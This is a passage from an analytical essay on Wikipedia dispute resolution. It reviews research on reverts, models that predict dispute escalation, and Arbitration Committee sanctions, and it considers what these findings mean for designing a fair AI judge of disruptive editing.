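The researchers measured how close-knit an editor's collaborators were by density, the share of pairs of collaborators who had also worked with each other. If Marta has worked with four people, they form six pairs, and if three of those pairs have worked together, her density is 0.5. They ignored articles with 25 or more registered editors in a month, where people may edit without noticing each other.

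Editors in dense networks had their work undone less often. The coefficients imply a reduction of roughly 11% to 24%, depending on the model, for an editor whose collaborators had all worked together compared with one whose collaborators had not. Editors in dense networks also undid others' work roughly 19% to 34% less often, and when their own edits were undone, third parties restored them more often.

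One reading is that close-knit editors comply better with the norms. They undo other people's work less, and they may also have learned to write edits that others accept. The other reading is that their allies protect them. Well-connected editors were no more likely than others to restore undone edits in general, but they were more likely to do so for people who had restored someone else's edits. The effect of density was also larger when the editor who restored the work had previously worked with the person whose edit was undone. One editor told the researchers that colleagues from other articles were "kinda looking out for me".

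The study doesn't show which reading is right because the researchers did not check whether the undone edits were any good. Under their definition, Marta breaks a norm each time she removes the lorries, and a friend of Colin's who puts them back is enforcing it. Coleman's theory also relies on favours, so evidence that editors exchange them fits both readings. The readings differ on whether an editor's friends would also restore a bad edit. A researcher could test this by comparing how often editors undo equally good edits by well-connected and isolated people.

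There is other evidence that personal ties affect decisions on Wikipedia. *Offline connections, online votes* (Schwitter, 2024) used 20 years of records and found that attending offline meetings affected how editors voted on candidates for administrator. Those are votes on people, though, and friends may have good information about each other. The legal scholar Florian Grisel applies the protection reading to Wikipedia's arbitration cases.

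We can't learn much about newcomers from either reading. Piskorski and Gorbatâi left out people with fewer than 25 edits because established editors often undo their work and nobody restores it. Gorbatâi's dissertation cites figures from Erik Zachte of the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, showing that editors erase more than one in four anonymous edits. Many of those are probably vandalism, but the figures don't show how many.

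Having an edit undone did not, on average, make editors in the study more likely to leave. But they were more likely to leave if they had to restore the work themselves, and more likely to stay if a third party restored it. If that pattern holds over many years, editors with allies will make up a growing share of those whose decisions a model could learn from.

### Predicting which disputes escalate

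Reverts show that people disagreed, but not what they said to each other. De Kock and Vlachos (2021), in *I Beg to Differ*, collected 7,425 talk-page disputes in a dataset called WikiDisputes. They found places where an editor had tagged an article as disputed, then looked for the nearest talk-page conversation involving that editor. Of 100 conversations checked, 88 were real disagreements.

They wanted to know what makes a disagreement constructive. As a proxy, they counted a dispute as unconstructive if its participants had escalated it to a volunteer mediator. Only 201 of the disputes they matched to mediation records met their criteria. They compared each of these with up to ten other disputes of the same length, so that a model could not identify escalated disputes just by their greater length.

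De Kock and Vlachos scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve. A model gets a high score if it finds most of the escalated disputes without raising many false alarms. Random guessing would score 0.121 and perfect prediction 1.

| What the model used | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.121 |
| Toxicity of the comments | 0.140 |
| Positive and negative words | 0.150 |
| Individual words | 0.213 |
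| Politeness and collaboration, including changes over time | 0.281 |
| Full conversation, read by a neural network | 0.373 |
| Full conversation plus edit summaries | 0.400 |

Toxicity was almost useless as a predictor, so a judge that looked mainly for rude comments would miss most of these failures. The best model did much better than chance but was still unreliable. In conversations of more than ten comments, the neural network's score rose from 0.198 halfway through to 0.292 at the end. An operator who waited for a better prediction would have less time to intervene.

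In the model based on politeness and collaboration, the strongest sign of escalation was frequent use of "you", while hedges such as "perhaps" were associated with a constructive outcome. More greetings were also associated with escalation on average, but greetings that became more common later in a conversation were associated with a constructive outcome. Colin can avoid all the warning signs by only pasting from the memoir, which never requires him to write "you", and he can also add "perhaps".

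Some of the word patterns may come from how De Kock and Vlachos built the dataset. "NPOV" was the strongest sign that a dispute would not escalate, while "WP", which editors use to cite Wikipedia's policies, was a sign that it would. The researchers took the disputes that did not escalate from articles tagged for problems including neutrality, and the ones that did from the mediation archive. A model might therefore have learned which group mentions neutrality more often, not whether discussing neutrality helps prevent escalation.

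De Kock and Vlachos also read 35 disputes and judged whether each was constructive. Their judgement matched the escalation label in 25 of them. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 55% and 84%. They acknowledged that people may not escalate a dispute because they don't know how or can't face the extra work. Asking for help can also be a good decision. Of the 386 mediations that volunteers had accepted and given a definite result, 237 were successes.

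### Tactics and argument quality

De Kock and colleagues later created Wikitactics, a smaller set of talk-page disputes labelled with the tactics people used. Their scale runs from 0 for insults to 7 for refuting an opponent's central point. They used separate labels for cooperative moves such as asking questions, suggesting a compromise and conceding.

The scale puts repeating an argument at level 4 and telling someone "You've said that before" at level 3, under "policing the discussion". So Colin scores higher for pasting the memoir a thirtieth time than Marta does for pointing it out. This is reasonable for a scale of how directly a comment engages with an argument, but a judge that used the scale to detect disruption would wrongly favour Colin.

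*An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (Zhou, Farag and Vlachos, 2024) used GPT-4 to label the tactics, tone, formality and types of uncertainty in each discussion, and to rate the overall quality of its arguments. The researchers then trained a small statistical model to predict the outcome from these labels and simple counts of words and phrases. When they checked 100 comments, GPT-4's labels were between 86% and 100% accurate, depending on the feature. Its choice of which of two discussions had better arguments matched a human's in 81 of 100 pairs.

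They used 213 Wikitactics disputes, about half of which had escalated, and 1,000 discussions about whether to delete an article. They measured the probability that the model would rank a random case with one outcome above a random case with the other, so guessing would score 0.5. These scores are not comparable with the WikiDisputes scores.

| What made the prediction | Escalated or not | Keep or delete |
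|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.644 | 0.909 |
| GPT-4o, shown 20 examples | 0.520 | 0.768 |
| Simple counts of words and phrases | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| Argument quality alone | 0.657 | 0.526 |
| All features together | 0.708 | 0.921 |

GPT-4's labels added almost nothing to the simple counts in predicting escalation. The most important feature was again the word "you", followed by the quality of the arguments and the number of hedges. Better arguments were associated with less escalation. GPT-4o did worse after seeing 20 examples than after seeing none, so giving a language model past cases does not guarantee it will learn how the community decides.

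### Deletion discussions

The models did much better on deletion discussions, probably because the task is easier. Editors say whether they want to keep or delete the article and give their reasons. An administrator then usually follows the majority, and keeps the article if there is no clear consensus. Zhou and colleagues replaced the votes in the text with a neutral marker but left in the reasons, which can still reveal a vote, as when an editor calls an article "clearly encyclopedic".

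Negative sentiment was by far the most important feature, and it predicted deletion. The researchers suggest that bad articles attract negative comments. A model could also do well just by counting the people who criticised the article. GPT-4o may have had a further advantage if its training data included some of the discussions.

GPT-4's score for argument quality alone predicted the result barely better than chance. But GPT-4 gave each discussion a single score, so a discussion in which both sides argued well would score high whichever side won. The finding therefore does not show that administrators ignored good arguments. To test whether better arguments win, researchers would have to rate each side separately and account for how many people supported it.

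Early votes might also sway the people who come later. Zhou and colleagues describe work by Elijah Mayfield and Alan Black, who trained a model to forecast the outcome of deletion discussions and tracked how the forecast changed after each comment. Such a model can show how much an early comment helps predict the result, but not whether later editors copied the first ones or saw the same problems with the article. Hiding the early votes from some participants would separate the two explanations.

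### Requests that nobody closes

In 2018 Jane Im, Amy Zhang and colleagues studied about 7,000 requests for comment (RfCs) from 2011 to 2017 and interviewed ten of the editors who closed them most often. According to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, editors formally closed about 57%. Roughly 10% ended informally because the participants overwhelmingly agreed, and 33% went stale without resolution.

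Some requests failed because the opening question was unclear or deliberately biased. Others failed because the participants bickered until the discussion was too long for a volunteer to work through, or because the topic was too obscure to interest outsiders. Zhang also told MIT News that too few people were willing to close difficult discussions.

Leaving a request for comment (RfC) unclosed can change how editors treat someone's behaviour. If nobody had closed the RfC on the bridge, Colin could have kept arguing with much less risk of a block, even if everyone had said exactly the same things.

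One week into a discussion, the researchers' model predicted with 75% accuracy whether it would close or go stale. Always predicting closure would have been right about 67% of the time on a typical sample, since about that share of discussions closed. The discussion's length and the participants' experience were among the most useful features. Someone who opens an RfC could use such a prediction to decide when to invite more people, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide whose arguments deserve attention.

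### Outcomes as labels

Michael Ruster's *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2016) came closest to building a detector of disruptive contributions from these records. He labelled comments in deletion discussions "disruptive" if they seemed to have got their author blocked and "constructive" otherwise. The classifiers were mediocre. "You" was a sign of disruption, as he had expected, but so was "I", which communication guides recommend. Many of the other predictive words were specific to Wikipedia.

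Even an excellent classifier of this kind would only have learned whom administrators block. Its labels count a polite editor who wastes other editors' time as constructive if no one blocks them, and a newcomer as disruptive if an administrator blocks them by mistake. Reverts, escalations and closures have the same weakness when used as labels, because they record what the community did, which may have been wrong.

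The harm is easy to overlook because copying the community's mistakes improves a model's test score. Suppose newcomers and veterans each make 1,000 contributions, and 50 in each group are disruptive. Editors remove 45 of the disruptive contributions from each group, but they also wrongly remove 95 legitimate contributions by newcomers and 19 by veterans.

A model that predicted every removal would score 100% against this record, even though 95 of the 140 newcomer contributions it marked for removal would be legitimate. A judge that made no mistakes would disagree with the record 124 times and score 93.8%. A developer who chose by score would therefore pick the model that treats newcomers unfairly.

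The problem is much smaller for M, because Sumi and colleagues wanted to know whether people were fighting over an article, and a person can check that by reading its history. Outcome labels are also fine for predicting what the community will do next, but they are misleading when a developer uses them to decide what the community should have done.

More recent studies look at Wikipedia's edits in finer detail. Zhang (2025), in *Decoding revision mechanisms in Wikipedia*, followed 76,525 sentences in 537 articles related to climate change through 140,593 revisions. Tracking sentences lets researchers see which claim people were changing, whereas M is a single number for a whole article. Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial governance under pressure*, studied edits to the pages of US politicians during the 2024 election. They annotated more than 1,700 edits by hand and combined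 this with predictions of how likely editors were to revert an edit. Some automated flagging tools also use these predictions.

Annotators can label a dispute independently of its outcome, as long as they don't know what the community decided. Zhou and colleagues estimated that paying people to label the tactics in about 28,000 comments would cost more than £3,100, at 40 seconds per comment. Deciding whether Marta was right to revert Colin would take much longer, because the annotator would have to read the memoir and the inquiry's 600-page report.

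## Arbitration outcomes: who is sanctioned and for what

The Arbitration Committee does some of that reading. It examines the evidence about each editor, votes separately on each finding and sanction, and publishes the result. An AI judge that had to rule on disruption and give reasons would produce something similar, so these decisions are a closer comparison than a count of reverts. Researchers have used the decisions to find out which behaviour the Committee punishes most heavily and whether it is more lenient with well-known editors.

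### Findings and sanctions from 2005 to 2007

Wikipedia's editors argued over whether Charles Darwin's biography should mention that he and Abraham Lincoln were born on the same day in 1809. The dispute went through two polls, a round of outside comments and a request for mediation before reaching arbitration, where the evidence ran to more than 30,000 words. The Committee banned two editors for a month, barred one of them from articles about either man, and formally thanked a third editor for counselling one of the two. It left other editors to decide whether the biography should mention the birthday.

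In *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder*, Hoffman and Mehra (2009) studied what the Committee usually does. The two law professors and fourteen students read all 283 cases that it closed between January 2005 and September 2007, and kept 268. Most of the cases they dropped had settled or ended for lack of evidence. For each remaining case, they recorded what misconduct the arbitrators found and what the arbitrators did about it. They sorted the more than thirty kinds of misconduct into six categories.

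| Category | Examples | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-social conduct | Incivility, harassment, legal threats, vandalism | 65% |
| Anti-consensus conduct | Edit wars | 47% |
| Editing violations | Breaking the rules on neutrality, sources, copyright or conflicts of interest | 42% |
| Impersonation | Sockpuppets, recruiting friends to edit on one's behalf | 28% |
| Contempt | Evading blocks or earlier rulings | 10% |
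| Article chaos | Pages that had become battlegrounds | 7% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because one case often involved several kinds of misconduct. Anti-social conduct was the most common finding, although rudeness barely helped De Kock and Vlachos predict which talk-page disputes would escalate to mediation. Arbitrators may find anti-social conduct more often partly because a single diff can prove an insult, while proving bias usually takes a long series of edits and a comparison with the sources.

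Hoffman and Mehra then used a regression to estimate how each kind of finding changed the chance of each sanction, holding the other findings constant. For a case that was average on every variable, the model predicted a 63% chance that the Committee would caution someone or put them on probation. The chance of a ban was 43% for a particular article and 23% for a whole subject. The chance of a ban from the entire site, usually for a year, was about 16%, with a margin of error from 11% to 21%.

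The chance of a site ban depended heavily on the type of misconduct.

| Findings in the case | Predicted chance of a site ban |
|---|---|
| Editing violation only | 6% |
| Typical case | about 16% |
| Either impersonation or anti-social conduct | about 21% |
| Impersonation and anti-social conduct together | 38% |

The Committee punished bad manners and deception more harshly than biased content. Editing violations were the only kind of finding that significantly lowered the chance of a site ban.

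The arbitrators did act against bias, but with a narrower sanction, the topic ban, which bars an editor from a subject. The predicted chance of a topic ban was 39.5% when they found an editing violation and 14.8% when they didn't. Violations of the NPOV policy, tendentious editing and the removal of citations accounted for most of that difference. Colin, from the bridge dispute, uses one account and insults nobody. On these figures he could expect a caution and perhaps a topic ban, and he could probably still edit everything else.

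Hoffman and Mehra attribute the pattern to the encyclopedia's needs. Volunteers who edit badly still want to write articles, so the Committee tries to keep and correct them, which the professors call "weeding in". It weeds out people who make life unpleasant for others or edit under false identities. One arbitrator, Steve Dunlop, told the professors that he considered whether editors contributed enough to make up for the trouble they caused.

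The Committee may also have matched each sanction to where the harm occurs. An editor who is unreasonable about one topic may be sensible about others, and a topic ban protects the articles on that topic as well as a site ban would. But someone who harasses other editors can do it on any page. The lower rate of site bans for bias therefore doesn't prove that the arbitrators thought bias mattered less.

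An AI judge trained on these cases would learn to detect different behavior depending on which sanction served as the label. If a developer counted only site bans as proof of disruption, the model would learn to look for insults and extra accounts, and would be unlikely to flag Colin. Topic bans would be a better guide to one-sided editing. They are also closer to the judge's own task, which would usually be to decide whether someone's contributions should count in one discussion.

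The figures are hard to apply to individuals because they describe cases, and a case can have many parties. If the Committee found that one editor had broken the neutrality policy and another had harassed people, and then banned only the harasser, the figures would still link an editing violation with a site ban. The categories also ignore degree, so an editor who was curt to colleagues counts the same as one who stalked them. And because arbitrators both write the findings and choose the sanctions, one who has already decided on a ban may look harder for findings to support it.

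Hoffman and Mehra's conclusion that Wikipedia's system ignores the content of disputes is true of the Darwin case but too broad as a general description. An arbitrator who finds that an editor broke NPOV must have compared the editor's text with the published sources to some extent.

### Lighter sanctions for prominent editors

Hoffman and Mehra recorded whether each party was an administrator, but not how long they had been editing, because they expected that information to be unreliable. *Canceling Disputes* (Grisel, 2023) examines the parties' standing in a larger set of cases, all 524 that the Committee decided between February 2004 and July 2020.

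Grisel measured an editor's standing by counting their edits to the pages where editors discuss Wikipedia's rules and governance, and to the talk pages of those pages. Grisel reasoned that prominent people take part in policy debates, on Wikipedia as elsewhere, and the editors interviewed for the study agreed. The median party to a case had made 1,170 edits to the policy pages and 218 to their talk pages.

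Among sanctioned editors, median edit counts fell as the sanctions became harsher, from high counts for editors the Committee admonished to low ones for editors it banned from a topic or the site. Two sanctions did not fit this pattern. Warnings, the mildest sanction, went to people with low counts, which Grisel attributes to experienced editors already knowing the rules. The Committee also removed administrator rights from people with a median of 2,738 policy-page edits, but only administrators can lose those rights, and most of them are prominent.

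Grisel's sample is weighted towards the Committee's early years. Hoffman and Mehra counted 373 completed cases by the end of 2008, which would be about 70% of Grisel's total. Many of the cases therefore come from a time when the Committee heard disputes that administrators and ordinary editors now settle without it.

Sneha Narayan presented an analysis of 203 arbitration cases from 2008 to 2024 on the panel *Understanding Governance Across Peer-Produced Knowledge Commons’ Lifecycles* (2025), at a conference of the International Association for the Study of the Commons. Editors of higher standing were more likely to receive warnings, and less experienced editors tended to receive more bans. Narayan and Grisel agree about bans but seem to disagree about warnings. The most likely explanation is that they categorized sanctions differently, since a warning in one study could be an admonishment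 in the other. Their cases also overlap for about twelve years, so Narayan's analysis is only partly an independent check on Grisel's.

### When the edits were counted

A site ban stops an editor from adding to their edit count, so if a researcher takes the counts years after the cases, the most harshly sanctioned editors will have lower totals partly because of their sanctions.

Grisel took the counts from XTools, a website that displays statistics about Wikipedia accounts and normally gives totals to date. The article gives no date for the counts and does not describe adjusting them to the time of each case.

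Suppose the Committee heard a case in 2010 against two editors who had each made 800 edits to policy pages. It permanently banned one and admonished the other, who went on to make 150 such edits a year. By 2020, XTools would show 800 edits for the banned editor and 2,300 for the admonished one. A researcher using those counts would find that the more prominent editor got the lighter sanction, although the two were equally prominent when the arbitrators voted.

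Milder sanctions could have smaller effects of the same kind. An editor under a topic ban can still discuss policy, but may lose interest or leave. Edit counts would then decline gradually from admonishments to site bans, much as Grisel found.

This is probably not the whole explanation. Many site bans last only a year, so some editors come back and their activity counts again. The measure also has an error in the opposite direction. The noticeboards and arbitration pages are in the same part of the site as the policy pages, so an editor who spends months complaining on them will look prominent. If quarrelsome editors tend to get harsher sanctions, this error would hide some of the pattern.

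Wikipedia records the date of every edit, so a researcher could measure the size of the problem by recounting each party's edits up to the day the case was filed. If the banned editors still had much lower counts, the timing of the measurement could not be the cause.

### Better behaviour, past work or powerful friends

Even if the count is correct, lighter sanctions for prominent editors could have several causes. Grisel considers two, which also arose with Piskorski and Gorbatâi's finding on undone edits. On Coleman's view, prominent editors would get lighter sanctions because they did less wrong. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu saw connections as a resource that people use to keep a dominant position, and on that view prominent editors would get lighter sanctions because their friends help them.

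The edit counts fit either reading, so Grisel interviewed 28 people over nine months, including current and former arbitrators, parties to cases, and editors who had commented on other people's cases. Interviewees described disputants gathering supporters before and during a case. One disputant had reportedly prepared her side for months and then won. Wikipedia forbids canvassing, but a long-standing editor said he and his friends made sure none of their planning appeared on the site.

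Supporters become visible when the Committee invites statements. In a case about how articles should cover drug prices, at least thirty editors submitted preliminary statements. In another, about an editor called Magioladitis who ran an automated editing program, eighteen otherwise uninvolved people wrote for or against him. Some praised how much work he had done over the years, although the complaint was not about that. When many statements are hostile, the accused may also not have time to answer them all.

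An arbitrator told Grisel that when enough people push for an outcome, the Committee finds it very hard to decide otherwise. An editor whom the Committee had sanctioned said that if ten people are quarrelling with one, restricting the one is the easiest way to end the quarrel. According to Wikipedia's guide to arbitration, the process aims to "break the back" of a dispute, and Grisel argues that the Committee often cares more about stopping the fight than about who was right.

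In the interviews, editors who lost have an obvious motive to blame a clique, and they may not know why the arbitrators voted as they did. Arbitrators have no such motive to admit that pressure works, so their statements deserve more weight. But a few admissions can't show how often pressure changed a result, and arbitrators who served in different years may be describing quite different committees.

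Grisel, whose view falls between Coleman's and Bourdieu's, accepts that experienced editors know and follow the rules better, but finds stronger evidence that they also use their position to escape the consequences of breaking them.

Some of the arbitrators' comments suggest a further explanation that does not require allies. One said that the Committee gives long-time contributors "more leeway". Another described asking whether an editor was a net positive or net negative for the encyclopedia, much as Dunlop had told Hoffman and Mehra years before. Grisel treats this credit for past work as part of the same phenomenon as having allies, because editors build up social capital by contributing. But someone who has quietly written 500 articles about beetles may have earned a lot of credit without making any friends on the site.

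Whether credit for past contributions is unfair depends on what the judge is deciding. A ban affects all of an editor's future work, so a volunteer committee has some reason to consider what the encyclopedia would lose. A judge deciding whether one argument should count in one discussion has much less reason to. An editor's 500 articles about beetles don't make their misleading claim about a bridge any less misleading, and a newcomer who made the same claim would be right to complain about being treated more harshly.

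Credit for past work and pressure from supporters are hard to separate in the archives, because long-serving editors usually have both. A tester could easily separate them with an AI judge by first varying the number of supporting statements with the diffs unchanged, then varying the account's record of useful work with the statements unchanged.

Administrators are a partial exception to the pattern. The Committee is willing to take away their powers, and a former member told Grisel that it did not want "bad cops". But it rarely takes away their right to edit. Editors call this the Super Mario effect, after the video game character who loses his special powers when he is hit but carries on as ordinary Mario. Ordinary editors have no such powers to lose, so they may lose the right to edit for a similar offence.

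### The arbitrators themselves

Konieczny (2017), in *Decision Making in the Self-Evolved Collegiate Court*, found that the Committee's decisions were mostly unaffected by the demographic factors he studied. He examined whether arbitrators' characteristics, such as nationality and experience, affected decisions, and whether arbitrators behaved differently while they were new to the job. Grisel and Narayan instead examined how the parties' standing was related to their sanctions. All three could be right if arbitrators were equally lenient toward prominent editors, whatever the arbitrators' own nationality or experience.

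The distinction also applies to juries of AI judges. If an operator tests five models and they agree on nearly every case, the choice of model makes little difference, but all five could still share a bias, such as favouring well-known contributors. The operator would have to change the parties to find out.

Agreement among arbitrators is weak evidence for another reason. Hoffman and Mehra found that almost all findings and sanctions passed unanimously or by a large majority, but current and former arbitrators told them that members had worked out their agreement in private, partly to appear united. Konieczny also found some evidence of conflict avoidance. Ten votes for a ban may therefore represent far fewer than ten independent opinions. Konieczny also found that some members were much more active than others and so had more influence, though all are formally equal.

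Konieczny's study found that lack of time constrained the Committee far more than earlier research on courts had suggested. Arbitrators are volunteers, and a case may involve years of edits by dozens of people. Reading those edits takes much longer than noticing that one party is a respected editor with eighteen supporters. Lack of time could be one reason for the pattern Grisel found, though neither researcher tested the connection. An AI judge can read more in an hour than an arbitrator can in a month, but this would help only if the operator gave it the edits as well as each side's account of them.

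### Who gets a hearing

Before the Committee can sanction anyone, somebody has to file a complaint and the Committee has to accept it. Standing may already have mattered in those steps.

*Conflict and Control*, a study of 1,483 proposed arbitration cases on English Wikipedia from 2004 to 2023, found that whether the Committee accepted a case was associated with the filer's standing, defined by their role, length of participation and number of edits. Grisel counted only 524 decided cases up to 2020, so most proposals probably never became cases and would be missing from any study of sanctions alone.

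French Wikipedia had its own Arbitration Committee of seven members, elected by the community for six-month terms. In *Managing conflicts between users in Wikipedia*, Jacquemin, Lauf and colleagues (2008) examined the roughly one hundred arbitrations it had handled by April 2006. Only 101 of about 31,000 users had been a party to one. The researchers grouped those 101 users by how much they had contributed and checked whether they had mostly filed complaints or answered them.

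| Contributions | Users | Mostly filed | Mostly answered | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 to 40,000 | 7 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2,800 to 12,000 | 23 | 39% | 44% | 17% |
| 600 to 2,800 | 31 | 32% | 58% | 10% |
| 1 to 600 | 40 | 15% | 75% | 10% |

Jacquemin and colleagues suggest that the biggest contributors had absorbed Wikipedia's principles and cared about enforcing them. They may also have known how to file a complaint. The top row covers only seven people, so 57% means four of them. The bottom row is more reliable because it covers 40 people, the smallest contributors, 30 of whom were in arbitration mainly because somebody had complained about them. But the researchers counted contributions up to April 2006, and a sanction before then could have kept a count low, as in Grisel's study.

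They also found that 77% of the parties had worked on at least one article that editors had tagged as a neutrality dispute. This suggests that many complaints about conduct began as disagreements about the text, although the French arbitrators, like the English ones, did not rule on whether an article was correct.

Spanish Wikipedia's committee lasted only two years. Editors created it in December 2006, modeled on English Wikipedia's committee, with seven active members and two in reserve. Candidates did not have to be administrators, but every member was one. Spanish Wikipedia had fewer than 100 active administrators at the time.

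*Evaluating arbitration and conflict resolution mechanisms in the Spanish Wikipedia* (Sefidari and Ortega, 2014) covers all 89 cases that editors had brought to the Spanish Wikipedia's arbitration committee. The committee dismissed 62 of the 69 cases (90%) brought by non-administrators and accepted 44% of those brought by administrators. Administrators were named as parties to the conflict in 78% of all cases, so the committee was often deciding whether to hear a complaint about its members' colleagues.

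This comparison avoids the problem with Grisel's edit counts, because the case summaries record whether each user was an administrator, and later edits would not change that. But it still compares unlike cases. Sefidari and Ortega point out that people may have misunderstood the committee's purpose, and if so, many of their complaints may have been outside its remit. The 89 cases also include some requests for CheckUser, a tool that helps trace accounts belonging to the same person. If administrators made more of those requests, part of the gap would not reflect how the committee handled disputes.

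The community voted to suspend the committee in December 2008 and to dissolve it in April 2009. Sefidari and Ortega think the high dismissal rate and the lack of ordinary editors among the members contributed to its failure. Their evidence is consistent with that, but committee members themselves also blamed delays (the average case took 44 days) and overly strict conditions for opening a case. Nobody can say how much each factor mattered, because only one committee failed and there is no similar one with mixed membership to compare it with.

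English Wikipedia's Committee has lasted much longer, and any editor can stand for election to it. But the Spanish example shows a weakness in every study of sanctions. A committee that dismisses nearly all complaints from outsiders produces few rulings on them, and those few might look even-handed while the unfairness lay in the cases it refused to hear. An operator who logged an AI judge's exclusions but not the complaints it declined to act on would miss the same kind of unfairness.

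### The missing measure of seriousness

No one who has compared sanctions across editors has had a separate measure of how badly those editors behaved. Grisel first assumed that graver breaches drew harsher sanctions, but later questioned this because of the interviews. If seriousness is measured by the sanction, a study can't show that the Committee was too lenient with anyone.

A fair committee and an unfair one can produce identical statistics. Suppose two committees each judge 100 established editors and 100 newer ones.

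| | Serious breaches (share banned) | Minor breaches (share banned) | Total bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair committee, established editors | 20 (60%) | 80 (10%) | 20 |
| Fair committee, newer editors | 60 (60%) | 40 (10%) | 40 |
| Unfair committee, established editors | 50 (36%) | 50 (4%) | 20 |
| Unfair committee, newer editors | 50 (72%) | 50 (8%) | 40 |

Both committees ban 20 established editors and 40 newer ones. The fair committee bans the same share of each group for the same kind of breach, but bans more newer editors because they commit more serious breaches. The unfair committee is twice as likely to ban a newer editor as an established one for the same breach. A researcher who saw only the last column could not tell the two committees apart, however many cases there were.

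Combining existing studies could narrow the gap a little. Hoffman and Mehra recorded what misconduct the Committee found but not how long the editors had been active, and Grisel recorded standing but not the type of misconduct. With both kinds of data, a researcher could compare prominent and obscure editors found guilty of the same misconduct, such as using sockpuppets. If prominent editors still got lighter sanctions, Coleman's explanation would look weaker. It would not be ruled out, because the same finding could cover an editor who used a second account twice and one who ran forty accounts for a year. The comparison would also still rely on the Committee's own findings, which favouritism can affect as easily as it can affect sanctions.

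A better measure of editors' behaviour would come from raters who didn't know the editors' names or the outcome. The raters would need to see the edits in order, since disruption is often a pattern, and to agree with one another reasonably well. Hiding an editor's standing would be difficult, because long-serving editors reveal their experience by citing obscure policies and mentioning old disputes.

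The raters could not rely on the evidence the parties submitted, either. An editor with ten determined opponents will have a much longer list of offences on the case page than an editor who behaved identically but had one tired opponent. The raters would have to draw their own sample from each editor's full history and include editors who were never parties to a case, since some of them may have avoided one only because nobody dared to file a complaint.

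## Case reports of organised manipulation and contested neutrality

Individual cases can show how editors manipulate a discussion and how other people find out, which counts of sanctions don't. Four cases are unusually well known: a secret mailing list, a dispute over the history of Jews in Poland, another over Israel and Palestine, and the ban on Larry Sanger.

Famous cases are not a representative sample. The Signpost's archive of arbitration reports includes many less dramatic disputes about tropical cyclones, article titles, administrators' behaviour and the summary boxes at the top of articles. A bigger problem is that a case exists only if somebody noticed the manipulation and complained. The four cases can therefore show that a method of manipulation exists and how people caught it, but not how common it is or how often it works.

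### A secret mailing list

In 2009 the Arbitration Committee received a leaked archive of emails from a private mailing list. Its members edited articles about Eastern Europe, and other editors accused them of using the list to plan reverts and recruit support in discussions.

Secret coordination defeats rules that set a limit for each person. Suppose Colin and four friends on a mailing list each revert Marta once in a day. None of them comes near the three-revert limit, but Marta has to revert five times to keep her text, and her fourth revert breaks the rule.

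Organised manipulation also misleads anyone who treats agreement as evidence, because someone closing a request for comment can see the same comments whether editors judged the question independently or repeated what they were asked to say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an editor who studies a yes-or-no question alone gets it right 70% of the time, and that both answers were equally likely to begin with. If five such editors agree, they are almost 99% likely to be right. If four of them are repeating what the fifth asked them to say, the probability is still 70%.

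According to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2010), the Committee examined what the list's members had done on Wikipedia and sanctioned ten of them. It banned two from the site, including an administrator, whose administrator powers it also removed. It barred the other eight from the topic, most of them for six months or a year.

Members objected that the emails were private and that someone had taken them without permission. Wikipedia also allows editors to talk to each other off the site, and people who share an interest in Polish history will often agree without planning to. No one could have told from the public edits alone whether members had organised their edits, because five friends who honestly agree may revert the same sentence as five who are following instructions.

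The emails could settle the question, but evidence from outside Wikipedia can be faked. Molly White, then a serving arbitrator, explained in *FAQ: Gamergate arbitration case on Wikipedia* (2015) that anyone could open an account on another site, pretend to be a particular Wikipedia editor and behave badly in the hope that the Committee would punish the real one. Checking who owns the account can also mean exposing a pseudonymous editor's identity, which Wikipedia's rules restrict. A judge that accepts leaked messages needs a way to authenticate them, especially now that language models can quickly write large numbers of believable emails.

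### The history of Jews in Poland

In February 2023 the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein published "Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust". They concluded that a group of editors had exploited Wikipedia's rules to add content that, in The Jerusalem Post's summary, absolved Poland of blame for antisemitism and Jewish suffering.

Editors can distort an article by misrepresenting its sources or by removing some of them. Colin could cite page 212 of the bridge inquiry for a claim that the page contradicts, and anyone with the report could catch him. Or he could quote the memoir accurately and remove the two engineering histories as unreliable. Every remaining sentence would then match its citation, but the article would still mislead its readers, and only someone who knew what the removed histories say could catch it.

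Editors named in the study denied distorting anything. They said the two historians had taken edits out of context and relied too heavily on the account of an opponent already banned from Wikipedia. Someone can check disputes like this edit by edit, but only if they know the history and can read the sources, many of which are in Polish.

The Committee accepted a case that March. Bri's *World War II and the history of Jews in Poland* (2023), a report in The Signpost, quotes one arbitrator, CaptainEek, as speaking of a "scholarly rebuke". The case officially covered the conduct of named editors in the topic area. According to Wikipedia's own article on the Committee, the arbitrators confirmed in their decision that source manipulation is a conduct issue. They can therefore punish an editor for misusing a book without ruling on what happened in the war.

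The Committee barred three editors from the topic. The American Israelite's *Wikipedia disciplines editors in Holocaust distortion dispute but sidesteps debate* reported that two of them had faced allegations of distorting Holocaust history. The third, who had tried to correct the distortions, received the same sanction for incivility. All three could appeal after a year.

The arbitrators also considered a site-wide ban. One of them, Wugapodes, argued for it at length, but it did not pass, as Bri (2023) reported in *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"*. While the case was open, the Committee blocked another account as a sockpuppet of Jacurek, an editor it had barred from Eastern European topics in the mailing list case more than thirteen years earlier.

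The decision also tightened the rules on sources. If an editor removes a source from an article in this area, nobody may restore it without first getting consensus, unless the source is a peer-reviewed paper, an academic book from a reputable publisher or an article from a reputable institution. An administrator can usually check what kind of publication a source is without knowing any Polish history. But the rule favours editors who remove sources, because removing an accurate newspaper report takes seconds and restoring it may take weeks of discussion.

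Klein criticised the Committee's "policy to steer clear of content". The usual defence, which White gave in a different case, is that editors have never given arbitrators authority over content. This describes the arbitrators' job fairly but doesn't address Klein's complaint that somebody should be correcting the articles.

The Committee had a reason to ban the third editor, since incivility drives people away whichever side it comes from. But if a rude editor is one of the few people willing to correct a distorted article, removing that editor may leave the distortion in place. The arbitrators ruled only on conduct, and they could not weigh this risk properly without deciding whether the article was distorted.

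Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee also asked the Wikimedia Foundation to produce guidance for researchers who write about individual editors, according to the Committee's noticeboard.

### Israel and Palestine

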